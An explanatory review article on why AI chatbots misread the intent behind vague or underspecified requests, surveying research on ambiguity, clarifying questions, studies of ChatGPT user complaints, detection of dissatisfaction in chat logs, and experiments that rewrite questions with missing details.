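# Why AI chatbots miss the intent behind vague requests, and how users react

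## What a vague request leaves out

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests that people type or speak in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how writing tends to continue and has then been trained further to act as an assistant. Users decide how much to say, and they often leave out things that matter. The chatbot then has to work out the user's intent, meaning what the user wants the answer to achieve, including unstated constraints and preferences. If it gets the intent wrong, the reply can be accurate and well written but useless to the user. Linguists and library scientists studied versions of this problem decades before chatbots existed, and machine-learning researchers now measure it directly.

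The request "recommend a dinner menu" leaves out how many people are eating, what they cannot eat, how much the cook can spend and how well the cook can cook. Each of these changes the best answer. Fish cooked at the last minute works for two people, but twelve guests need a dish that can stay in the oven while the host talks to them. One vegan guest rules out most standard menus, and a careless suggestion could endanger a guest with a nut allergy. Lamb is too expensive for a small budget, and hollandaise is probably too difficult for a beginner. No single menu suits all of these households, so a chatbot that answers at once can either pick one household and write for it, or give a generic answer that is acceptable to most users but not tailored to any of them, such as roast chicken, a salad and a vegetarian alternative.

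In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried to list such omissions systematically by having language models write the follow-up questions a helpful person might ask before answering. For someone making a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered diet, number of servings and time available. For a five-day Swiss trip starting from Basel, they covered budget, preferred activities and company. The models wrote an average of 9.32 questions per request across 1,881 requests, but the limit was ten, so the average mainly shows that they nearly always filled the list. Annotators judged the questions for a sample of 154 requests, and a majority found about 76% of them important.

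### Underspecified, ambiguous, vague

An underspecified request, such as "Recommend a dinner menu", omits information needed to tell which of several answers the user wants. "Ambiguous" is a narrower term for a request whose words allow two or more distinct readings. "What is a bank?" can be about money or about rivers. Grammar can also create ambiguity. In "I saw a man with a telescope", either the speaker or the man has the telescope. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025) uses this textbook sentence, among others, to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. The dinner request has only one reading, but it lacks the information needed to choose a menu.

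Linguists reserve "vague" for words without a fixed boundary. Coffee beans are expensive at $20 a pound and not at $1.50, but people find it hard to say whether they are expensive at $9.25. A request for "a cheap menu" is vague in this sense. Its possible readings lie along a scale, so there is no short list to choose from. In everyday speech, a "vague request" is any request that leaves too much open, which is close to what researchers mean by "underspecified". Some sentences are underspecified without being ambiguous or clearly vague. One of Huang's examples is "Paracetamol is better", which leaves out what it is better than.

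It also matters whether the missing item is a fact or an expectation. Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh contrast two requests in *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*. A request to solve "x + y = 36" for z leaves out information that anybody would need to answer it. Anybody with the skill can fulfill a request to draw America's founding fathers, but the request doesn't say whether the picture should be historically accurate. A history student expects accuracy, while a writer planning a creative retelling may not. Google's Gemini drew public criticism when it produced a racially diverse group of men for a request of this kind, though Hopkins and colleagues point out that the picture would have suited the writer. Errors like this differ from hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, and fact-checking will not catch them.

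For factual questions Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, who tested whether models act on the ambiguity they can recognise, use six kinds of ambiguity:

| Kind | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The year or date | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with one name | "Who is Ben Stone?" |
| Version | Which form of the same work | "Who played Annie?" (films of 1982, 1999 and 2014) |
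| Scope | How broad or fine the answer should be | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" |
| Meaning | Which sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (translation or cultural symbol) |
| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" |

"Who was the president?" can be classified as ambiguous, or as having one meaning but lacking a date, and this choice has a large effect on the statistics. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 3,580 requests from five datasets that researchers use to test chatbots. It labeled only 1.87% as ambiguous, 18.27% as lacking something essential, and 76.17% as open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would do (a request could carry several labels). Su and Cardie, by contrast, cite a finding that over half the questions in a widely used question-answering dataset have several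 plausible answers. Much of the gap may come from how questions are classified, since a question with no date counts as ambiguous in the second scheme and probably as incomplete in the first.

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) call a request underspecified whenever the user's goal can't be inferred with certainty from what the user wrote. Nearly every request meets that definition, so they also grade severity. Their classifier placed more than 23% of 600 English requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations in the worst grade, where a good answer is difficult without the missing information. The classifier was a language model, which may have misgraded some requests. Many of the users had experience with chatbots, so Herlihy and colleagues suspect that the rate is higher among novices. Even with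 these limitations, this is the most useful of these figures because it counts only the omissions that make a good answer difficult.

### Why people ask this way

The simplest reason people leave out details is to save effort. Speakers omit what they expect the listener to supply, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) traces this habit to the principle of least effort, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf set out in 1949. Typing "Recommend a dinner menu" takes a few seconds, while adding the guests, allergies and budget takes a minute or two. A short request can be a sensible gamble, since the user saves time if the first menu happens to be fine.

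People also assume that the listener shares their situation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the knowledge and beliefs that two speakers share their common ground. Speakers add to it through grounding, in which they keep going until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that the traditional principle of least effort cannot explain such exchanges, because under it the speaker should produce a complete and proper sentence at the first attempt. They replace it with a principle of least collaborative effort, under which two people try to keep their joint work small. Often they do less work overall if one says something rough and the other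 helps repair it.

Someone who brings this habit to a chatbot makes a rough request and expects help with the rest. A spouse would know who is coming to dinner, while a chatbot may have the date, an approximate location and some notes from earlier chats, but little else of the context a couple shares. Huang asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "When did we become a unified country?" and the model answered about the United States.

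Other users leave things out because they do not know them yet. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) draws on taped interviews with librarians to describe how a question takes shape. It starts as a visceral need, perhaps only a dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words. It then becomes a conscious need, which the person can describe in a rambling way, and after that a formalized need, a clear statement of the question. The librarian usually hears the compromised need first, which the person has recast to fit what the library seems able to deliver. A skilled librarian works back from there. One of the librarians recalled a man who wanted material on "contact terminals". The librarian found out which kind he meant by suggesting the spring type, as in jacks, and then soldered ones, both of which he rejected before saying he meant the wrapped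 type.

*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) bases a theory of search on the same difficulty. ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge", an idea from Belkin's earlier work. A person recognises that they don't know enough to deal with a problem, but generally can't specify what they need, because they came to the system for the knowledge they lack. A search engine that treats the query as a description of the ideal document therefore relies on a description the person generally can't give. Belkin and colleagues analysed the problems of a small sample of 35 people and judged, intuitively, that ordinary query matching seemed appropriate for only two of them.

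*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the draft without being able to say why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The chatbot asks what type of unique tone, but the user is not sure. The user then finds a highly emotional draft too much and a milder one too distant. They discover only after several more turns that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

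People often tell chatbot users to write better prompts. This can help those who left out details to save effort or because they forgot that the chatbot can't see their kitchen, but it doesn't help the essay writer, who had no further instructions to give.

### The replies open to a model

A model can respond to an underspecified request by assuming one reading and answering directly. It can also hedge by covering several readings in one reply ("if it is a formal dinner..., if there are children..."), ask a clarifying question, or refuse.

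Herlihy and colleagues use the request "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" to weigh how useful a reply is against the effort it demands from the user. A plain yes is quick to read but of little use if the model has assumed the wrong event. A hedged reply may contain the right advice, but the user has to find it. Asking one short question adds a turn and can make the next reply much better, but a long list of questions drives people away. Herlihy and colleagues call more than three questions an interrogation.

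Hedging also fails for some tasks. Saparina and Lapata give the database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The two readings need different code, and blending them makes no sense. Their alternative is to list up to five readings, each with its answer underneath. This works well for the film request but not for dinner, because four omitted details with three possible values each already make 81 menus.

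Researchers classify these replies differently. Suppose a chatbot writes a menu for four and then asks whether anyone is vegetarian. Su and Cardie would count the reply as both an answer and a clarifying question. Herlihy and colleagues would not count it as a direct response, because their definition allows no questions. Under the definitions in *It Depends* (2025), a reply that lists possible interpretations cannot count as a clarification, even if it ends with a question. Differences between studies in the rate of clarifying questions may partly reflect such rules.

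### Working out the intent and doing the task

A direct answer combines two jobs: working out what the user wants, and then doing it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate them in a formula:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ (over all intents) P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The left side is the probability that the model gives a particular reply after the conversation so far. It equals the probability of that reply given an intent, multiplied by the probability of that intent given the conversation, summed over every intent the user might have. The first factor, P(reply | intent), describes how the model carries out a task once the task is clear, and the second, P(intent | conversation), describes how it infers the user's intent from the conversation.

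A model can be excellent at a task and still misread what the user wants. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes a suitable menu 95% of the time when it knows what the household needs. Given only "recommend a dinner menu", it assumes an ordinary family dinner for four 60% of the time and a cheap vegan dinner for twelve 2% of the time. Leaving aside menus that would suit both, the family has a 57% chance of getting what it wants and the vegan host has a 1.9% chance. Perfect menu-writing would raise the host's chance only to 2%, and always assuming the most likely intent would reduce it to zero.

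Liu and colleagues argue that when a conversation offers few clues, a model relies on patterns from its training and answers as if for an "average user". Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, looked for such defaults using 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", with no country named. They gave English and Chinese versions to seven models and labelled 2,520 replies by hand. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts assumed the United States, and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts assumed China. Without that requirement, replies to English prompts often stayed general or compared several countries, so the models could account for the missing country.

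A German worker who writes in English could still get American rules. This may be because the model defaults to answers for the most common user, or only because its training text contains more about American law than any other country's. *Contextualized Evaluations* found signs that default answers suit Western, educated and affluent users best, though agreement between human and model judges was only weak to moderate. In *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalisation, models without information about the user consistently gave American or Western answers to questions that depend on location.

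A model also cannot consider a reading it does not know. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film has no reason to ask which one the user means, and will answer "Scarlett Johansson" without indicating that the question is ambiguous. On a standard set of ambiguous questions, Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models tended to know more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of knowing them all.

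The formula assumes that once the intent is fixed, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect the reply. This is reasonable for direct answers but not for clarifying questions, which make sense only while several intents are still possible. A model that knew about the vegan dinner for twelve would have no reason to ask about diet. Because the formula takes intents one at a time, it gives the question a probability close to zero. Whether to ask depends on how widely the probability is spread across intents and how much harm a wrong guess would do. A wrong guess about dinner usually does little harm, but even a small chance that a guest has a nut allergy justifies the question.

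## The ChatGPT complaint study

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people to share ChatGPT conversations that had disappointed them and explain what had gone wrong. The most frequent complaint was that ChatGPT had not understood what the user wanted, and researchers cite this study more than any other for that finding. Every conversation in the final data was with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced repeatedly, so the results reflect chatbots as they were in 2023.

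### How the complaints were collected

Kim and colleagues took their complaint categories from earlier research. They searched for papers on the limitations of language models, which returned 1,249 results, or 866 without duplicates, and kept the 59 that discussed problems a user would notice in a reply. From these they drew up 19 specific complaints and sorted them into seven categories. The categories overlap, so a disappointing tone, for example, belongs to both the category for missed intent and the one for format.

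They then recruited 107 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant looked through the past 30 days of their ChatGPT history for conversations with a practical purpose and at least one bad reply. The instructions described the seven categories to help them remember. Participants submitted a link to each conversation, marked the bad replies in it and ticked one or more categories for each. They rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10 and explained it in their own words. They also pointed to the later message in which they had tried to fix the problem and rated how well it had worked, or explained why they had not tried.

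Participants earned £6 for two conversations, £1.50 for each further one up to a limit of five, and 75p for each extra bad reply. This gave them a reason to look hard for bad replies, and perhaps to include some that had hardly bothered them.

The 107 people submitted 511 bad replies. After filtering, 377 remained, from 94 people and 249 conversations. Kim and colleagues removed one participant who gave contradictory answers. They also removed 16 individual replies, and 20 conversations that were too old, poorly remembered, held for fun or held with GPT-4. These removals account for at most 41 of the 58 conversations dropped, and only if the excluded participant had submitted the maximum of five and each of the 16 replies was the only one in its conversation.

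### What people complained about

| Category | What was wrong with the reply | Times chosen | Share of choices | Mean severity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did not reflect the user's intent, instruction or context | 168 | 32.2% | 5.56 |
| Depth and originality | Too general, unoriginal or lacking variety | 107 | 20.5% | 5.09 |
| Format and attitude | Wrong length, structure, tone or attitude | 106 | 20.3% | 6.14 |
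| Accuracy | False, outdated or inconsistent | 83 | 15.9% | 6.52 |
| Transparency | Reasoning hard to understand | 27 | 5.2% | 4.81 |
| Refusal | Avoided answering | 27 | 5.2% | 6.37 |
| Ethics | Unlawful, harmful or biased | 4 | 0.8% | 6.25 |

The 32% for intent is a share of the 522 category choices, and participants could tick several categories for one reply. As a share of the 377 replies, the 168 intent choices would be about 45%. Kim and colleagues also calculated the proportion of each participant's bad replies that involved intent, which averaged 47%. This per-user average is the better figure because a few people submitted far more replies than the rest and have a large effect on the raw count.

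Overly general or unoriginal content came second, with 107 complaints. Some of these probably have the same cause as the complaints about intent, since a model that writes for an average user gives generic answers. Participants also often ticked intent together with other categories, including in more than half of the complaints about transparency. This suggests that some people ticked it simply to say that the reply was bad.

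Participants rated inaccuracy as the most severe problem on average, but Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only between accuracy and depth. The study therefore doesn't establish that users mind a false answer more than one that misses the point.

Some of the statistics contain errors. Kim and colleagues report a test statistic of 9.93 with six degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.01 to show that the per-user frequencies differ between categories, but that statistic gives a p-value of about 0.13. The frequencies range from 0.47 for intent to 0.01 for ethics, so the statistic is probably misprinted and the differences are real. They also give the standard deviation of the intent frequency as 0.03 in one table but as 0.30 and 0.39 for two subgroups in another, so the 0.03 almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point. This error matters because they concluded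 that complaints about generic content vary unusually widely from user to user by comparing their standard deviation of 0.35 with the 0.03 and similar values for the other categories.

### What users did next

| Response | Example | Times used | Mean effectiveness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling out the intent | "Recommend a healthy dinner menu using tomatoes" | 183 | 6.04 |
| Pointing out or correcting an error | "It was wrong" | 73 | 4.19 |
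| Repeating the request | The same words again, or just "more" | 45 | 4.04 |
| Changing the task | Accepting information from 2021 when the latest is unavailable | 12 | 5.17 |
| Nothing | Moving on or ending the conversation | 164 | – |

About a third of the tactics counted in this table are "nothing". The share is closer to 44% of the 377 bad replies, because one message could count under several tactics. One participant ended a conversation because "there was no common understanding" and further explanation did not seem worth the effort.

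Spelling out the intent was the most common tactic and got the highest ratings. According to the results section, it resolved 67% of the complaints where users tried it, but in the discussion, Kim and colleagues write that about 42% stayed unresolved, which would mean a success rate of 58%. On either figure, this is the study's best evidence that missing information was part of the problem, since supplying information often led to a better reply. The evidence is indirect, because the tactic includes messages such as "make it shorter" and a second attempt might have gone better anyway.

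The overall success rate is harder to establish. Kim and colleagues report that users tried a tactic in 66% of cases and that 58% of those attempts worked, which would mean 38% of complaints were resolved. Yet they put the resolved share at only 28%. The numbers would fit if 58% were the share of attempts that failed, since 42% of 66% is about 28%. But spelling out the intent, which worked 67% of the time, would then account for about 123 of some 131 successes, leaving about 8 for the other tactics in 130 attempts. Part of the discrepancy may come from the paper's flow diagrams, which count a reply more than once if it drew several complaints or tactics. Either way, between 62% and 72% of complaints stayed unresolved. In about half of those, the user had tried nothing, so the abstract's claim that 72% remained unresolved "even when using tactics" is misleading.

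### Does it help to know how chatbots work?

Participants also rated their own knowledge of language models from 1 to 7, and Kim and colleagues compared those who chose 1 to 3 with those who chose 5 to 7. Accuracy made up 11.8% of the complaints in the low-knowledge group and 17.4% in the high-knowledge group, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that people with little knowledge tend to have more complaints about accuracy. The low-knowledge group complained more about generic content (27.0% against 17.7%) and refusals (8.6% against 3.9%).

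Low-knowledge users were also more likely to do nothing or repeat themselves, and they rarely corrected errors. They resolved 23.5% of their complaints, compared with 29% in the other group. That gap is small, and complaints about intent made up almost the same share in both groups, at 29.6% and 31.6%. If missed intent were mainly a problem for people who don't understand the technology, the difference would probably be larger. But self-rated knowledge is a crude measure, and the share of complaints about intent can stay the same while the number of complaints falls.

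### What the study can support

Kim and colleagues asked only for bad replies, so they cannot tell how often ChatGPT failed. A participant who had received hundreds of good replies that month could not report them. The 32% and the 0.47 describe the mix of complaints, which depends on memory, payment and the available categories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their self-reported data may include recall errors, and that users of other chatbots might complain about different things.

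The intent category also covers much more than vague requests. It includes any reply that fails to reflect the user's "intent, instruction, or context". Someone who clearly asks for 100 words and receives 300 can fairly tick it, and so can someone who dislikes the tone. The study shows that people who were unhappy with GPT-3.5 often felt misunderstood, but it doesn't show how often they had left out something the model needed.

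### Complaints about newer models

For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students at an American university to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and report any conversation, good or bad, that they found worth reflecting on. A browser extension stored each report with a link to the conversation and the student's purpose and verdict. The paper does not name the ChatGPT version.

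Students judged that 45 of the 194 usable conversations, or about 23%, had failed in some way. The most common failure was misinterpretation, where ChatGPT answered a different question or framed it unhelpfully, which accounted for 15 of the 45. That share, a third, is close to the 32% in the earlier study only by coincidence, because Ojewale and colleagues gave each conversation a single label, while Kim and colleagues counted every box that a user ticked. The 15 cases are about 8% of all reported conversations. This is closer to a failure rate than anything in the older study, but the students still chose which conversations to report, and they were probably least likely to report routine ones.

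Conversations in which ChatGPT misinterpreted the request got an average satisfaction rating of 2.80 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for those with factual errors. Kim and colleagues found the opposite order for severity. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that students noticed only some of the factual errors. This seems plausible, since users can usually tell when an answer misses the point but may never find out that it is false. The difference may also be due to chance, since one group had 15 conversations and the other had seven.

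Misinterpretation again covers more than vague requests. One student pasted in a passage for grammatical analysis, and ChatGPT failed to recognise it as a quotation even though it was in quotation marks. A leftover category for unexplained dissatisfaction, meanwhile, includes a student who found some brainstorming "really generic". The student thought this was inevitable because ChatGPT "doesn't actually know much about me", which is a fair description of an underspecified request. Only three of 26 requests for plans and advice failed, although these might seem the most likely to suffer from unstated preferences. The students may have explained themselves well, or a passable plan may have been good enough.

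Other recent studies also record this complaint, though not always as the most common one. In *Putting HUMANS first (2026)*, which covers audio models, 13.2% of 621 cases of dissatisfaction involved misunderstood intent and 17.2% involved overly long replies. The share for intent is lower than in Kim and colleagues' study partly because complaints were divided into 25 categories instead of seven. *Towards Trustworthy AI (2025)*, a study of problems that users reported with several chatbots, has a separate category for misread intent. One example comes from a user of Anthropic's Claude who had to supply all the context, so the complaint is not limited to ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks (2026)* surveyed users of several chatbots about the features they wanted. Of 159 answers, 19 named long-term memory across conversations, which would supply some of the context that people leave out. Only image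 and video generation was named more often.

### Dissatisfaction in the user's next message

Ojewale and colleagues needed the students' notes to see many of the failures. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. Nothing in the transcript showed this. Chatbot companies have vast numbers of transcripts but far fewer notes of this kind, so they would benefit if users' messages showed when a reply had disappointed them.

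Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on the English part of the data that Kim and colleagues published. They used 824 user messages from 107 conversations. Of these messages, 147 (17.8%) came directly after a reply the user had marked as bad. The task was to pick out those 147 from the text.

The study scores methods by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that follow a bad reply, and recall is the share of all messages following a bad reply that the method flags. A method can be set to flag few messages or many, so the measure averages precision across that range. Random guessing would score 17.8% on this data and a perfect method 100%.

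The best score from the user's message alone was 33.1%. Saito and colleagues got it with a small version of BERT, an older type of language model, which they trained on part of the data. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, which they gave only instructions and at most two examples, scored about 26%. Both beat chance, but a company that relied on either would miss many unhappy users or flag many contented ones. The BERT model also scored 32.0% from ChatGPT's reply alone, so for that model the user's reaction was hardly more informative than the reply that provoked it.

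Comparing a message with the user's previous one sometimes helped. One method, which looks for messages that stand out from the others, rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when given both messages. For example, a user who had asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop followed up with the single word "SHORTER". That word is hard to interpret alone, but read with the original request, it shows that the bio was too long. Adding the previous message did not help the trained BERT models or GPT-5.1.

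Other messages show no sign of dissatisfaction, even in context. A user who was collecting unusual uses for a brick wrote "10 more", disliked the ten that came back and wrote "5 more". A pleased user could have typed the same thing. Users can also correct ChatGPT without marking its reply as bad. In one of the new Japanese conversations that Saito and colleagues collected, the user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme in mind. Most people would call that a misread intent, but the user had not marked the reply as bad. Comparing a message with the previous one did not give the same advantage in Japanese, Polish or Spanish, though the Spanish sample had only six conversations.

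Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised the scores by making the task easier. However, Kim and colleagues had required users to mark only one bad reply per conversation, so some users may have left others unmarked. Saito and colleagues had to count every unmarked reply as acceptable, so a detector that correctly spotted those bad replies would have lost points.

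The study's largest gap is that Saito and colleagues had to leave out 50 of the 157 English conversations, nearly a third, because the user stopped right after the bad reply and there was no next message to examine. In a company's records, these conversations could look just like those of people who got what they needed and left.

### Learning from chat logs

Dissatisfaction is easier to study when users complain in the chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from two public collections and marked every message that reacted to the model's previous reply. Late in a conversation, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback of this kind, and most of it was negative. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback messages, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Human readers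 are much better at finding feedback, but they too can only find dissatisfaction that the user has expressed.

Liu, Zhang and Choi also checked whether poorly written requests had caused the bad replies. They scored the quality of requests that led to negative feedback and compared them with a random sample. They found no clear difference in the collection of everyday tasks, but in the other collection, where people mainly came to compare models, the requests that led to negative feedback were slightly worse. As far as their scoring can detect, poor writing therefore explains little of the negative feedback.

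When the researchers trained a model on replies rewritten to address the complaints, it improved on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex requests. Praise was an even less reliable guide. Users often praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest. They had two models revise replies that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the criticism and 89% with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. Another model judged whether each revision worked, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check, so the percentages are approximate.

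They then looked at cases where only the revision informed by the criticism had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which of the two revisions was better. It chose the fixed one in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Developers often use models as judges in this way, and one who did so here could conclude that user feedback was worthless when it had produced the better reply.

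Before running this test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed all criticism that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed this filter. The filter is sensible, because a model that learned from this user to make every pasta recipe vegan would annoy most of the others. But it also removes much of the evidence about unstated intent, which differs from one user to the next. The vegan user's complaint shows that the right recipe depends on what a person eats, which is true for everyone, and a developer could use it to teach a model when to ask about diet if the filter had not removed it.

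## The same question asked vaguely and in full

Complaints rarely show whether the user's wording or the model's ability caused a bad reply. Researchers can separate the two by asking a model the same question twice, first as the user wrote it and then with the missing detail added. If the second answer is better, the model could do the task and only lacked information. The comparison works only if the fuller version adds the missing detail and nothing else, which is hard to do.

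### Rewriting with the answer in hand

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, made this comparison with four sets of factual questions that developers use to test models. Each question has a stored answer that a model must match to score. To find the underspecified questions, they tried ten models as classifiers and chose the most accurate, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3. It agreed with existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, and with an expert's labels on 77% of another 150.

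The classifier then sorted 3,824 test questions. It marked 15.9% as underspecified in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to solve. Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and HotpotQA fell in between. The classifier errs about a quarter of the time, so these rates are rough, and the 15.9% for TriviaQA could be mostly mistakes. Test sets for chatbots also contain underspecified requests. Three models each judged that about 53% of the requests Malaviya and colleagues examined needed more context.

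In all four sets, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse on the underspecified questions than on the others. But those questions may also have been harder in other ways, so Huang and colleagues had the same two models rewrite them. The rewriter received the question, the stored answer and the classifier's explanation of what was unclear. It had to keep the question's core intent and reword it so that the stored answer was indisputably correct. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten.

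When asked "Who is the richest club in the championship?", GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the reference answer is Manchester City. Gemini rewrote the question to ask which English Premier League club had the highest revenue in the most recent financial reports. The new wording specifies the competition, the date and the meaning of "richest", and GPT-4o then answered Manchester City.

| Question set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
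|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0% | 73.4% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 42.2% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% | 92.8% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% | 51.5% | 42.0% | 54.6% |

For these scores, a language model judged whether each answer matched the stored one. A second measure, which counts shared words, showed gains of 7.8 to 20.3 points, except that Gemini lost 1.6 points on TriviaQA. Scores on TriviaQA probably rose least because quiz writers already try to include everything a contestant needs in the question.

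Huang and colleagues call the gains an upper bound because the rewriter knew the answer and could choose the reading that led to it. A chatbot doesn't know the expected answer in advance. In English football, the Championship is the second division, where Leicester City has played in recent years and Manchester City has not, so GPT-4o's first answer was defensible. The rewrite moved the question to another league, a change nobody could have worked out from the original wording.

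Other rewrites made the task easier. One FRAMES question is who was King of Siam when the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history took place. The rewrite names the attack, the Bath School bombing of 18 May 1927, so the model no longer has to identify it. The rewrite of a HotpotQA question mentions the "colonial period", and the answer is "colonial colleges". Huang and colleagues checked for such leaks and found that, on average, rewritten questions shared few words with their answers. That check would miss the hint about the bombing because it shares no words with the king's name.

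They also didn't rewrite the questions that were already complete, which would have shown how much a rewriter with access to the answer helps when no details are missing. The missing details probably have a smaller effect than the table suggests, especially for FRAMES.

Missing details can also change which of two models looks better. Malaviya and colleagues invented plausible details for their requests, such as a user's budget or expertise. Without these details, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When the judges and the models both had the details, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. A developer who tests only on vague requests could choose the model that is worse at using what people tell it.

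### Questions about pictures

For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 86,052 questions that people had posted with pictures on nine Korean websites, and kept 653 (0.76%) for a test they call HAERAE-Vision. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to include the missing information, and three people checked the rewrites against the pictures. One user had removed a hook and asked how to take out the part that remained. The rewrite specifies a metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hanger. Another user asked, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" The rewrite adds the name of the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest in which the dragons appear.

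A model scored each reply against a checklist of one to five points drawn from a human answer on the site. None of the 45 models tested reached 50% on the original questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 48.5%, followed by GPT-5 with 48.0%. Choi and colleagues tried the rewritten questions on six models, and all six improved, by 7.8 to 21.7 points. GPT-5 rose to 57.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.7%. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 43.0%. Choi and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most, but GPT-5 Mini, which is also smaller than GPT-5, gained the least.

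Scores on the originals are low partly because of how Choi and colleagues chose the questions. They removed every question that three older models could answer reasonably well, which was 87.6% of those left at that stage. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would fail on an ordinary forum question. The researchers also removed questions of taste, such as which outfit looks nicer, and questions whose answers change from day to day. The remaining questions are mostly missing facts, so the experiment can't show how much a chatbot would gain from knowing a cook's budget or a writer's taste.

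The rewrites also give the model information it would otherwise have to work out itself. The user with the ceiling fitting had already shown it in the picture, and a person looking at the picture might not have needed any more information. A written description means the model doesn't have to recognise the object, so part of the gain may come from correcting misread pictures. GPT-5.1 was also allowed to look up names that the human answer implied, so some rewrites may contain hints, as in the study by Huang and colleagues.

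Choi and colleagues repeated the test with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The gains were only 3.2 to 6.6 points, and GPT-5 Nano, which had gained most in Korean, gained least. The researchers attribute the difference to Korean cultural knowledge. By their count, gaps in this knowledge caused 19.0% of the errors that remained after rewriting in Korean, while cultural gaps caused 2.7% of those in English. For example, some models mistook orange bags beside a rural road for wasp traps, but Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags for winter snow. A rewrite that names an unfamiliar object or television programme supplies some of this knowledge, which may explain part of the larger Korean gain.

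Choi and colleagues also tested whether web search could replace the missing details. GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions with search and 57.6% on the rewritten questions without it. GPT-5 Mini scored 51.1% and 53.0%. Both models did best on the rewritten questions with search, where GPT-5 scored 59.7% and GPT-5 Mini 56.7%. Choi and colleagues conclude that search cannot compensate for an underspecified question, because "How do I do this?" contains nothing specific to search for.

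That conclusion is too strong, because search alone gave GPT-5 about 79% of the gain that rewriting did, and GPT-5 Mini about 75%. GPT-5.1 could also use search while writing the rewrites, so the "without search" condition had some help from search too.

### A correct figure for the wrong question

A vague question about money can have a different correct figure for each reading, whereas many test sets mark a model wrong for choosing the wrong reading. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied this with Indian mutual funds in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*. The question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least five defensible answers. One reason is that investors can buy the fund directly or through a distributor, whose commission raises the fees. Over the same three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. On an investment of one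 million rupees, the difference is about 29,300 rupees.

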